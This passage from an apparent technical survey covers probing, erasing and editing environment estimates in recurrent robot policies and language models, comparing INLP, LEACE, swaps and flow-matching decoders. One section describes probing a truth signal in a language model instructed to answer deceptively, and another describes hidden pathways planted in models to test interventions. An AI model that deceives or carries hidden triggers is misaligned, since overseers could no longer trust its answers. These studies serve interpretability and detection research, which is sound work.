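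The theorem does not rule out a probe with a fixed number of hidden units, because its first layer can compensate for the same change of coordinates, and adding two such probes gives a larger one outside the class. The theorem also assumes that the output matrix has as many independent rows as the layer has units. Language models can meet this condition because they have thousands of possible outputs, but the last layer of Pan and colleagues' policy appears to have far more units than there are outputs, so that policy cannot. Two policies with identical actions could therefore differ arbitrarily in the dimensions of that layer that don't affect the output.

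### Choosing a quantity that the policy can infer

A badly chosen target can lower a probe's score however strong the probe is. An earlier section gave one example, a hand that can feel a cube's weight but cannot separate mass from gravity. Quadrotors have a similar problem. A rotor spinning at speed Ω produces a thrust of k·Ω², where k depends on the propeller. If all four rotors spin at a fraction u of their top speed, a level drone of mass m accelerates upwards at

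4k·(u·Ω_max)² / m − g = g·(r·u² − 1), with r = 4k·Ω_max² / (m·g)

where r is the thrust-to-weight ratio. Mass and rotor strength affect vertical flight only through r. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, measured a real drone at 0.925 kilograms. Its rotors can produce about 56.5 newtons together against a weight of 9.1, so r is about 6.2 and the drone hovers with its rotors at 40 percent of top speed. A drone with twice the mass and twice the k would hover at 40 percent too. If its inertia, rotor torque and air drag were also doubled, it would respond identically to every command, and no amount of ordinary flying could distinguish it from the lighter one. A push of known strength could.

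Suppose a policy flies these four drones equally often and its memory contains only the thrust-to-weight ratio. This example uses invented numbers and rounds gravity to 10 m/s².

| Mass | Maximum thrust | Thrust-to-weight ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 40 N | 4 |
| 1 kg | 80 N | 8 |
| 2 kg | 40 N | 2 |
| 2 kg | 80 N | 4 |

A probe for the ratio scores an R² of 1. A probe can determine mass when the ratio is 8 or 2, but when the ratio is 4, either mass is possible. The best possible probe for mass scores 0.5 and a linear one scores 0.47, so a stronger probe gains almost nothing. It would be wrong to conclude from the low score that the policy had learned little about its drone.

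Predicting a single value for each parameter can also give a combination that no drone has. For example, in arbitrary units, a drone with k = 1 and Ω_max = 2 has the same maximum thrust per rotor, k·Ω_max² = 4, as one with k = 4 and Ω_max = 1. A probe that minimizes squared error and cannot distinguish the two drones predicts the averages, k = 2.5 and Ω_max = 1.5, which give a maximum thrust of about 5.6 instead of 4.

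### Decoding a distribution of drones

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by decoding a whole distribution of drones. Like the legged robot of Kumar and colleagues, their policy uses a separate module instead of a recurrent memory. The module compresses recent history into a vector of 8 numbers, the *latent*, which the policy receives as an input. They collected 20,000 pairs, each made up of a simulated drone's 19 physical parameters and the latent the module produced for it.

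They then trained a decoder by conditional flow matching, a method that learns to move random points step by step until they are distributed like the data. With θ₁ for a real parameter vector, θ₀ for a random one, ẑ for the latent and τ between 0 and 1, they formed the mixture

θ_τ = (1 − τ)·θ₀ + τ·θ₁ + a little noise

and trained a network v to predict the direction from the random vector to the real one by minimizing

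E ‖ v(θ_τ, τ, ẑ) − (θ₁ − θ₀) ‖²

To decode a latent, the probe draws a new random vector and follows v for 50 small steps. Different starting vectors lead to different drones, so repeating this gives a distribution over drones. The probe is very strong because it uses about 5 million weights to interpret 8 numbers.

They tested the decoded parameters by replaying recorded flights of the real quadrotor. Ten times a second, they decoded one set of parameters from the latent, inserted it into a conventional flight controller, and compared the controller's motor commands with the policy's. They did the same with a decoder that predicts a single set of parameters, and with the drone's measured parameters randomly altered by up to 50 percent. The table gives the typical error, where 1 is full motor speed, followed by the correlation over time.

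| Flight | Flow matching | Single prediction | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight in 5 seconds | 0.032, 0.72 | 0.059, 0.08 | 0.141, 0.20 |
| Figure of eight in 10 seconds | 0.034, 0.71 | 0.064, 0.15 | 0.151, 0.08 |
| Figure of eight in 15 seconds | 0.032, 0.78 | 0.073, 0.17 | 0.154, 0.10 |
| Hover, 100-gram load attached off-centre | 0.031, 0.81 | 0.064, 0.61 | 0.156, 0.21 |

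Flow matching had about half the error of the single prediction, and its commands followed the policy's much more closely over time. This is good evidence that the latent is better described by a set of possible drones than by a single drone.

The comparison with the conventional controller is weaker evidence that the policy acts on the decoded parameters. That controller receives the same flight commands and sensor readings as the policy, so some agreement would arise whatever the latent contained. A controller with the measured parameters held constant would show how much agreement arises this way, but the comparison does not include one. The baseline with random parameters changed them ten times a second, which made its commands erratic. One of the training objectives also required a network to reconstruct the physical parameters from the latent, so the latent may be easier to decode than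 one trained only for reward. The replay never changes the latent, so it can't show how the policy would respond to a different one.

Decoded parameters can be useful even if the policy does not use them. Zhang and colleagues simulated the policy on drones with the decoded parameters and used the results to tune a higher-level controller during flight. When the motors responded more slowly than normal, this tuning cut the average position error by 23 percent compared with fixed settings, although the errors varied widely between flights. The simulations also predicted how far disturbances would push the real system sideways, but they predicted vertical motion less accurately.

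### Memory as a value gradient

The thrust-to-weight ratio is a good target because the right motor command depends on it. Researchers often treat a policy's memory as an approximation of the belief, and Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much of the belief it contains. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) develop a general theory and argue that the memory needs only the part of the belief on which the best action depends.

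They consider systems whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the action, with a cost of q(x) + c(u) at each moment. Let V(x) be the lowest possible future cost from state x. Its gradient λ, the *value gradient*, measures how much that cost would change if each component of the state changed slightly. The best action is the u that minimizes

c(u) + uᵀ g(x)ᵀ λ

The action therefore depends on the state only through g(x) and λ. In a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian sensor noise, λ is a matrix P times the state, and the memory can store P·x̂, where x̂ is the running estimate of the state. It doesn't need to store the estimate's uncertainty.

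A linear probe can miss an environment parameter that is encoded in a memory of this kind. For example, suppose x changes at the rate a·x + u, the cost is ½(x² + u²), and the hidden parameter a is either 0.75 or −0.75. Then λ = P·x, where P = a + √(a² + 1), so P is 2 when a is 0.75 and 0.5 when a is −0.75. The best action is −λ. Suppose the memory holds x and λ, so that the output layer only has to return −λ. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero for each value of a, neither x nor λ correlates with a, and a linear regression for a has an R² of 0 even though the policy's action depends on a. But λ² − x² is positive when a is 0.75 and negative when a is −0.75, so a quadratic probe like Lee and Kondor's can identify a whenever x is nonzero.

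In this example, the memory already reflects the correct value of a. When a policy still has to infer a, the problem is nonlinear because the unknown a multiplies the state. Leeftink and colleagues' exact result for noisy observations does not cover that case, and their extension to nonlinear systems is an approximation.

They tested whether training produces such memories in a simulated oscillating system where the policy observes only one of two state variables. They computed 500 optimal trajectories and the value gradients along them, then ran the trained policies from the same starting points. For each policy, they fitted a linear probe from its 64 memory values to the value gradient. For comparison, they also fitted a linear probe on the true state, and it scored an R² of about 0.87. The table shows four of their six memory designs. The numbers in brackets are the differences from the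 true-state probe's score, which they recalculated for each policy.

| Memory design | Trained on reward only | Trained with the value gradient as an extra target |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 (−0.140) | 0.932 (+0.066) |
| GRU, a simpler gated network | 0.870 (+0.003) | 0.950 (+0.088) |
| minGRU, a GRU whose gates ignore the memory | 0.885 (+0.024) | 0.915 (+0.055) |
| S6, a state-space model | 0.909 (+0.049) | 0.920 (+0.060) |

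When the policies trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly beat the true-state probe. The theory therefore describes what a memory can hold, but training on reward does not reliably produce such a memory. The LSTM, the design used in OpenAI's robot hand, did worst. However, the probe had to predict both components of the value gradient, and a policy can act well using only one, because the action directly affects only one of the system's two state variables.

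A linear probe suits this experiment better than a strong nonlinear one. Along an optimal trajectory, the state and the time determine the value gradient, so a strong probe could compute it from any memory that contains an accurate estimate of the state. Every design would then score well, whether its memory stored the value gradient or only the state.

### Causal tests with nonlinear maps

The choice between linear and nonlinear maps also matters when an experimenter changes the memory. To copy only the friction estimate from one run to another, the experimenter needs an invertible map φ from the memory to new coordinates, one of which represents friction. The experimenter applies φ to both memories, copies the friction coordinate from one to the other, and applies the inverse of φ to get a memory from which the policy can continue. If behaviour changes as predicted, the test supports the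 hypothesis that the policy uses that coordinate as its estimate of friction. A linear φ can only represent friction as a linear function of the memory, while a nonlinear φ can use any invertible transformation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ may be any invertible function, such a test can succeed for practically any network and any hypothesis about how it computes its answers. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that no two inputs lead to the same internal state, and that some state in every layer leads to each possible output. The internal state then identifies the entire input, so φ can be chosen so that each swap yields a state that produces the output the hypothesis requires. Because φ can do the computation itself, a successful test gives no evidence about how the network computes its answers.

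They also trained such maps for a language task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The hypothesis was that the model tracks the order in which the names recur. With a flexible nonlinear map, swapping this variable gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and during training their success roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

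Restricting φ makes the test informative again, because a simple map cannot do much of the computation itself. Using a linear map assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues advise doing so where there is reason to believe this assumption, and give no general rule for other cases. Testing on new data also helps. The learned map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. For a policy, the equivalent is to fit φ in some environments and test the swaps in others. One can also fit φ to an untrained policy, where the swaps should not produce the predicted behaviour.

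Linear maps can be misleading too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. A map can combine a direction that merely distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot hand's memory has a coordinate m, which is +1 for heavy cubes and −1 for light ones and has no effect on anything. Another coordinate, s, tightens the grip when positive and loosens it when negative, and it is 0 in ordinary runs. Let φ rotate the two by 45 degrees:

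v = (m + s) / √2, w = (m − s) / √2

Copying v from a light-cube run into a heavy-cube run gives m = 0 and s = −1. The grip loosens, which looks like a response to a lighter cube, even though the policy never uses m.

They found such cases in real language models with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In one, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the next verb was singular or plural. In another, changing two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B could change the tens digit of a sum as if they had changed whether to carry a one. But deleting those dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent. They caution that networks can compensate for deleted parts, so a small loss does not prove that the dimensions were unused.

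Their other check looks at where the ordinary internal states lie. For a genuine feature, such as subject number controlling verb number, the states for singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For a false feature, the states for both groups of inputs lie in a region where the output does not change, and the groups differ along a direction roughly perpendicular to the one that controls the output. In the robot-hand example, heavy and light cubes both have s = 0 in ordinary runs, so the check would show that the swap itself caused the change in grip.

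## Removing the parameter from the memory

To test whether a policy uses a parameter that a probe can decode from its memory, an experimenter can delete the part of the memory that encodes the parameter, let the policy continue, and compare its behaviour with an ordinary run. A walking policy that relied on an estimate of friction should walk worse on floors with unusual friction. If its behaviour doesn't change, the policy probably didn't use the estimate, unless a second copy remained in the memory.

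### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this test on the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They asked which grammatical properties BERT uses to identify a word from its last internal vector, a list of 768 numbers. The word was included in BERT's input, and BERT identified it correctly 94 percent of the time.

They deleted each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

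1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project every vector onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the probe's weights respond with zero. This deletes the directions the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and stop when it does no better than always giving the most common label.

Almost any deletion damages a network, so they repeated each test with the same number of randomly chosen directions.

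| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
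| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest result is for phrase boundaries, which probes found with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always giving the same answer. Deleting the boundary information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from context, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

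Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not track importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy after removal is −0.09 (p = 0.87). But that loss includes damage that any deletion of the same size would do. Removing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy by 87 points, and removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. Subtracting the control's loss from each property's loss raises the correlation to about 0.6, but six properties are too few to distinguish that from zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that decodability and importance are unrelated.

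Elazar and colleagues also tested whether each removal had deleted too much. They gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy returned to 97 percent when the removed labels were the 12 parts of speech, but only to 74 percent when they were grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have deleted other information too.

### A memory with two units

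An invented memory with two units shows why INLP deletes too much, and how it can also delete too little. Let θ be the environment parameter and n something else the policy keeps track of, such as its speed. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The memory is

h₁ = θ + n, h₂ = n

Policy A acts on h₁ + h₂ = θ + 2n, so it uses θ, while policy B acts only on h₂ = n and does not. In a correct test, removing θ from the memory should change A's actions but not B's.

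The best linear probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals θ exactly, and its R² is 1. INLP deletes the direction (1, −1), which replaces both units with their average:

h₁ = h₂ = n + θ/2

The first probe now always returns zero, but a new one trained on this memory reaches an R² of (½)² / (1 + ¼) = 0.2. Policy A still acts on θ + 2n. Policy B now acts on n + θ/2, so the removal has introduced θ into a policy that had ignored it. The test therefore gives the wrong answer for both policies, since A uses θ but its behavior doesn't change, and B's behavior changes although it didn't use θ. A second round of INLP deletes the remaining direction and leaves (0, 0), so both policies stop working. Removing two random directions would also delete everything, so that control can't show whether the loss of θ caused the failure.

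INLP fails here because the probe's direction differs from the direction in which θ enters the memory. Only h₁ contains θ. The probe gives h₂ a negative weight only to cancel n, but INLP projects out the probe's whole direction, including its h₂ component.

*LEACE* (2023) avoids this problem. The paper proves that no linear probe can beat a constant answer if and only if every unit has zero covariance with the parameter. It then derives the linear change that achieves this while moving the memory as little as possible, and names the method least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). For the two-unit memory, the steps are:

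1. Subtract the mean, which is already zero.
2. Whiten the memory, meaning change to coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Here u₁ = h₁ − h₂ = θ and u₂ = h₂ = n will do.
3. Find the direction in these coordinates that covaries with θ, which is u₁, and set it to zero.
4. Change back to the original coordinates. Since h₁ = u₁ + u₂ and h₂ = u₂, the memory becomes (n, n).

Policy A now acts on 2n, having lost θ and nothing else, and policy B still acts on n. Both verdicts are right. In general, with μ for the mean memory, Σ for its covariance matrix and σ for the list of covariances between each unit and θ,

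LEACE(h) = h − σ · [ σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) ] / [ σᵀΣ⁻¹σ ]

The first bracket is the best linear prediction of how far θ is from its average. LEACE multiplies this prediction by σ, which is (1, 0) here, so h₂ doesn't change.

| Removal | Memory afterwards | R² of a new probe for θ | Policy A acts on | Policy B acts on | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (θ + n, n) | 1 | θ + 2n | n | 0 |
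| INLP, one round | (n + θ/2, n + θ/2) | 0.2 | θ + 2n | n + θ/2 | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Delete h₁ | (0, n) | 0 | n | n | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 0 | 2n | n | 1 |

Deleting h₁ also prevents every linear probe from decoding n, but it halves the influence of n on policy A. This deletion is the two-unit version of spectral attribute removal, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between units.

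These differences are large in real networks. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than a constant guess, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11, so the choice of method changed the conclusion about where BERT relies on parts of speech.

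The paper also reports removing part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, while a random removal left it at 0.69. Using only spectral attribute removal, the older method, would have overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

For a continuous parameter such as friction, LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes that minimize squared error, so a nonlinear probe or a nonlinear layer of the policy may still recover the parameter. In the value-gradient example of the previous section, neither memory value correlates with the hidden parameter a, so LEACE changes nothing, although the policy's action depends on a. An unchanged return after LEACE is weak evidence that the policy doesn't use the parameter, unless a nonlinear probe also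 fails to recover it from the modified memory.

### Complete removal and collateral damage

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, set two standards for such interventions. The intervention should be complete, so that nothing of the target property remains, and it should cause no collateral damage to other properties. They call the second standard selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. To measure both, they train separate validation probes on data that the intervention did not use. For a removal, with k possible values and δ for the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap,

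completeness = 1 − [ k / (k − 1) ] · δ(validation probe's output, uniform distribution)

Collateral damage is how far the intervention moves the validation probe's output for another property, scaled to between 0 and 1.

They tested BERT on choosing between singular and plural verbs. The target was the number of the subject, and the property to leave unchanged was the number of a noun closer to the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving the other property unchanged. A completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one of the subject's two possible numbers a probability of about 83 percent on average. An edit called AlterRep, which uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each vector towards the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72 on the same two measures.

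Canby and colleagues explain the low scores for removal in a way that also applies to policies. A vector edited to change the subject's number corresponds to a real sentence, the same one with "boys" in place of "boy". But the subject of an English sentence always has a number, so a vector with the number deleted resembles nothing the validation probe was trained on, and the probe's output may be arbitrary. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a failure of the probe rather than of the removal. Later work has adopted the same standards. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses them to score four methods.

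The two-unit example suggests training the validation probe on the modified memory. A probe trained on the original memory would learn h₁ − h₂, and after one round of INLP it would return zero for every environment, as if the removal were complete. Only a probe trained on the modified memory can detect the remaining information about n (R² of 0.2), which policy A still uses. Probes can also fail to detect collateral damage. Deleting h₁ halves policy A's response to n, but a probe can still decode n perfectly from h₂.

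In a closed loop, erasing one parameter from the memory can also erase other information, even when the simulator draws every parameter independently. If a robot moves more slowly on ice, speed correlates with friction in its memory, so LEACE deletes part of the speed estimate along with the friction estimate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a successor to LEACE, called SPLINCE, that may help. It gives the same guarantee but preserves the covariance between the internal state and a chosen label, which could be speed for a walking robot.

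### Deleting what the probe reads and deleting what drives behaviour

A removal can be complete and clean but target the wrong directions. Tiwari and colleagues studied this with a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384.

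They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False", which they estimated with gradients. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features. They then deleted different sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

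| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |
| Chosen for alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading about three times as much as deleting the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Deleting the probe-aligned features also removed more of the internal state's length, 13.9 percent compared with 5.7 percent, so the size of the deletion doesn't explain the difference in flipped answers. Deleting a larger set of 54 shared features flipped 27 percent of the answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips don't come from garbled output.

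In the last row, deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so that direction did affect behaviour and the probe was not at fault. Ranking by alignment ignores whether a feature is ever active, and a feature that is always zero contributes nothing to the probe or the model. The results come from one model, one layer and one task. To apply the method to a policy, one could replace the preference for "True" with an action, such as the torque at a finger joint, and delete the directions that rank highly for both the probe and the action.

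The probe's reading is also a poor measure of whether a removal mattered. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a recurrent network with 256 memory units to predict what happens next in simple control tasks. A linear probe on its memory detected whether the network's recent predictions had been bad. Deleting the probe's direction lowered the probe's score more than deleting any of 50 random directions, and Aadithiyan takes this as evidence that the network uses the signal.

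Removing the direction that a probe reads from the memory necessarily lowers the probe's score. The network's error in predicting the next step, which measures its behaviour, did not clearly change in any of five training runs. A decision about when to check a real observation changed in three of the five, but that decision is made by applying a threshold to the probe's score.

### Repeating the removal at every step

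After an experimenter removes the parameter from a policy's memory, the policy can infer it again from new observations. In the earlier example with one noisy friction reading per time step, if the experimenter deletes an estimate built from twenty readings, the next four would allow an R² of 0.8. The policy may therefore recover before the robot has taken a full stride.

Non-recurrent networks can also recover deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers could rebuild the property from nonlinear traces and from neighbouring words. A recurrent policy could also use new sensor readings.

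*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* gives a second reason to expect recovery. The study measured how fast, on average, two simulations drew apart when they differed by a tiny disturbance. The rate was consistently negative for trained policies, so the disturbance shrank, whereas untrained networks amplified it. The trained policies also soon returned to their normal cycle of activity after larger disturbances to the memory. Removing the parameter once is a disturbance of this kind, and in Aadithiyan's network the effect of one removal on the probe's score faded by roughly 5 percent a step.

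To keep the parameter out, the experimenter has to repeat the removal at every step, and *LEACE* contains a suitable procedure for the layers of a language model. If one fits a removal for each layer on the unmodified network and then applies them all at once, they may fail, because the first removal changes what the later layers receive. The paper instead fits the first layer's removal, applies it, computes the second layer from the modified states, fits that layer's removal, and so on. Time steps can take the place of layers:

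1. Run the policy in many environments up to the first step, fit LEACE on the memory and apply it.
2. Let every run continue one step from its modified memory, then fit and apply LEACE again.
3. Continue to the end of the episode, then test the fitted removals in environments that played no part in the fitting.

For an LSTM, the parameter has to be removed from the hidden and cell states together, since a copy left in either one can affect later actions. It should also be removed before the network processes the current observation. Removing it afterward would also delete what that observation revealed about the parameter, and the test is meant to show whether the policy relies on its memory.

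A single removal can still measure how quickly a policy recovers, as the whole-memory resets did for the robot hand. If the policy uses its friction estimate, the gait should worsen after the removal and then improve as the probe's score rises again. Removing the estimate at every step measures how much worse the policy does when it never has one. The random-direction control must follow the same schedule, because a disturbance that is harmless once can make a robot fall when repeated at every step.

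### When the memory leaves its normal range

Return may drop after a removal only because the network received a memory unlike any it had in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal.

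Grant and colleagues call such a departure from ordinary states harmless if it lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The risk from removing a parameter is greatest when it has only two values. If floors are either slippery or rough, LEACE moves the average memory for both kinds to the same point between them, where there may be no ordinary states. If friction is drawn uniformly from a range, the average value is an ordinary one. Even then, the memory can indicate average friction while the feet slide as they would on ice, which is an abnormal combination.

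LEACE moves each memory by a distance proportional to how far the decoded parameter is from its average, so the policy's behavior can be checked for signs of an abnormal memory. When the estimated friction is close to average, the memory hardly changes, and the policy should behave almost normally. When it is very high or low, the policy should act as it would at average friction, for example by taking strides that are too long on ice. A policy that falls on every floor, or twitches in ways it never does at any friction, has probably received an abnormal memory. For a control that matches both the number of directions and the size of the change, the experimenter should move each memory along a random direction by the same distance that LEACE moved it.

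Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that measuring how far the modified memory lies from ordinary ones is a poor safeguard. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network into unusual states, so the researchers knew which interventions had depended on them. Distance to the nearest ordinary state did little to identify those interventions. Its score, for which 0.5 is chance, was between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task and never above 0.62 on any task.

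A test on later parts of the network did better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it takes in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test identified interventions that relied on a planted pathway with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

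To apply the test after a removal, one would keep the units between the memory and the action within the ranges they take when the robot walks normally. If the return recovers, abnormal activity probably caused the drop. If the robot still walks badly on ice, the missing estimate is a better explanation, although an abnormal combination of individually normal values could also be the cause.

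## Editing the belief and checking the behaviour

Editing a decoded estimate is a more specific test of whether the policy uses it than removing the estimate. If a robot hand uses its estimate of a cube's mass, deleting the estimate should make it handle the cube worse, but many other kinds of damage to the memory would have the same effect. Changing the estimate from light to heavy should make the hand grip a light cube as it would grip a heavy one, which damage rarely causes by accident. An edit is also less likely than a removal to push the memory outside its normal range, because an ordinary run with a cube of the new mass could produce much the same memory.

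An edit can even improve behaviour. At the start of an episode, the memory contains no information about the cube's mass. If the experimenter writes in the correct value, a policy that uses the estimate should do better than usual in the first few seconds. A wrong value should make it do worse until new observations correct the estimate. Damage to the memory could explain the worse performance but not the improvement.

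### Three ways to edit a memory

The results depend on the editing method, as the two-unit memory from the previous section shows. In that memory, h₁ = θ + n and h₂ = n. Policy A acts on h₁ + h₂, so it uses θ, while policy B acts on h₂ alone. A correct edit that raises θ by 1 should change A's action by 1 and leave B's unchanged.

The easiest edit is to add the probe's weight vector to the memory, because the experimenter already has it. Here the weights are (1, −1). Adding them leaves h₁ + h₂ unchanged and lowers h₂ by 1, which suggests, wrongly in both cases, that A ignores θ and B uses it. The probe's prediction, h₁ − h₂, rises by 2, so an experimenter who checked only the probe would think the edit had worked.

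The edit fails for the same reason INLP did. The probe's weight on h₂ only cancels n. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same problem in neuroscience, where a linear decoder of brain scans can give a large weight to a location that carries no information about the stimulus, because that location shares noise with others that do.

A second method adds the difference between the average memories at two values of θ. In the two-unit memory, the average is (0, 0) at θ = 0 and (1, 0) at θ = 1. Adding the difference, (1, 0), changes A's action by 1 and B's by 0, as it should. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a formula that converts a probe's weights w into this kind of direction, with Σ for the covariance matrix of the memory:

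pattern = Σ·w

The two units have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, so Σ·(1, −1) = (1, 0). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the weights (1, −1) a filter and the converted direction (1, 0) a pattern. LEACE, the removal method from the previous section, subtracts along the pattern.

However, average differences also include the effects of anything else that varies with θ. Suppose θ is a payload, and the robot's speed n falls by 0.5 for every unit of payload. The average difference is then (0.5, −0.5), which changes A's action by 0 and B's by −0.5. The 0 is accurate for A's ordinary runs, where the loss of speed cancels the payload's direct effect, but it doesn't show that A uses its payload estimate. If the experimenter has also recorded n, they can recover (1, 0) by fitting each unit as a linear function of θ and n together and keeping the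 coefficients of θ.

The third method, a swap, copies the memory from a run in an environment with a different θ. If the two runs match in everything else, the copied memory differs from the original by exactly (1, 0). A swap makes no assumption about how the memory encodes θ. An earlier section described a memory that holds x and the value gradient P·x, where P is 2 or 0.5 depending on the hidden parameter. This memory averages zero for both values of the parameter, so the difference between the averages is zero and adding it does nothing. Copying the memory between two runs with the same x replaces 2x with 0.5x, and the action changes as it should.

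| Edit | Change in the memory | Policy A (uses θ) | Policy B (ignores θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result for raising θ by 1 | | 1 | 0 |
| Add the probe's weights | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Add the average difference | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Swap from a matched run | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Swap from a run in which n is also higher by 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The last row shows why matching matters, and matching is the hard part of the method. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) swaps internal states between runs of robot policies only at the first time step, because the robot starts both runs in the same position. This would not work for an environment parameter, because the memory contains no estimate of it at the first step. In a simulator, the experimenter can change the environment instead of the memory. Akkaya and colleagues did this, in effect, when they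 redrew the physics in mid-episode. The policy then acted in one environment with a memory from another, and that memory already matched the position of the fingers. Redrawing a single parameter in this way would be a well-matched swap.

Matching is easier when the policy keeps its estimate of the environment in a separate vector. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) tests a robot policy of this kind on one door using the vector it formed on a different door that opens the same way. The test replaces only the vector, leaving the robot's pose and speed unchanged.

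An experimenter can also use the probe to read the old value and the pattern to write the new one. With θ̂(h) for the probe's prediction and p for the pattern, scaled so that adding it once raises the prediction by 1,

h_new = h + (θ_new − θ̂(h))·p

In the two-unit memory, this formula gives (θ_new + n, n) whatever the old value was, leaving n unchanged. Adding a fixed vector would instead shift every estimate by the same amount.

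If none of these edits changes the behaviour, the direction may be wrong, or no single added vector may be enough. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes these explanations by training a vector to produce the desired output. If the trained vector works and the others don't, the others had the wrong direction. But a trained vector can work for reasons unrelated to the parameter, as a later part of this section explains.

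### The share of the expected change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand grips a light cube with a force of 4.0 N and a heavy one with 7.0 N. During a run with the light cube, the experimenter changes the mass estimate from light to heavy, and the grip rises to 5.5 N. The edit's share of the expected change is

share = (edited − original) / (target − original) = (5.5 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 4.0) = 0.5

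A share of 0 means the edit had no effect, and a share of 1 means the hand gripped the light cube exactly as it grips a heavy one. A negative share means the grip changed in the wrong direction.

The 7.0 N grip comes from a hand holding a heavy cube, and some of the extra force may arise because the cube pushes the fingers away from their target positions. No edit during a light-cube run can reproduce that part. A fairer target than 7.0 N is the grip after the whole memory is swapped for that of a matched heavy-cube run. If that swap gives 6.0 N, the memory accounts for 2.0 N of the difference, and the edit produces 1.5 / 2.0 = 75 percent of that.

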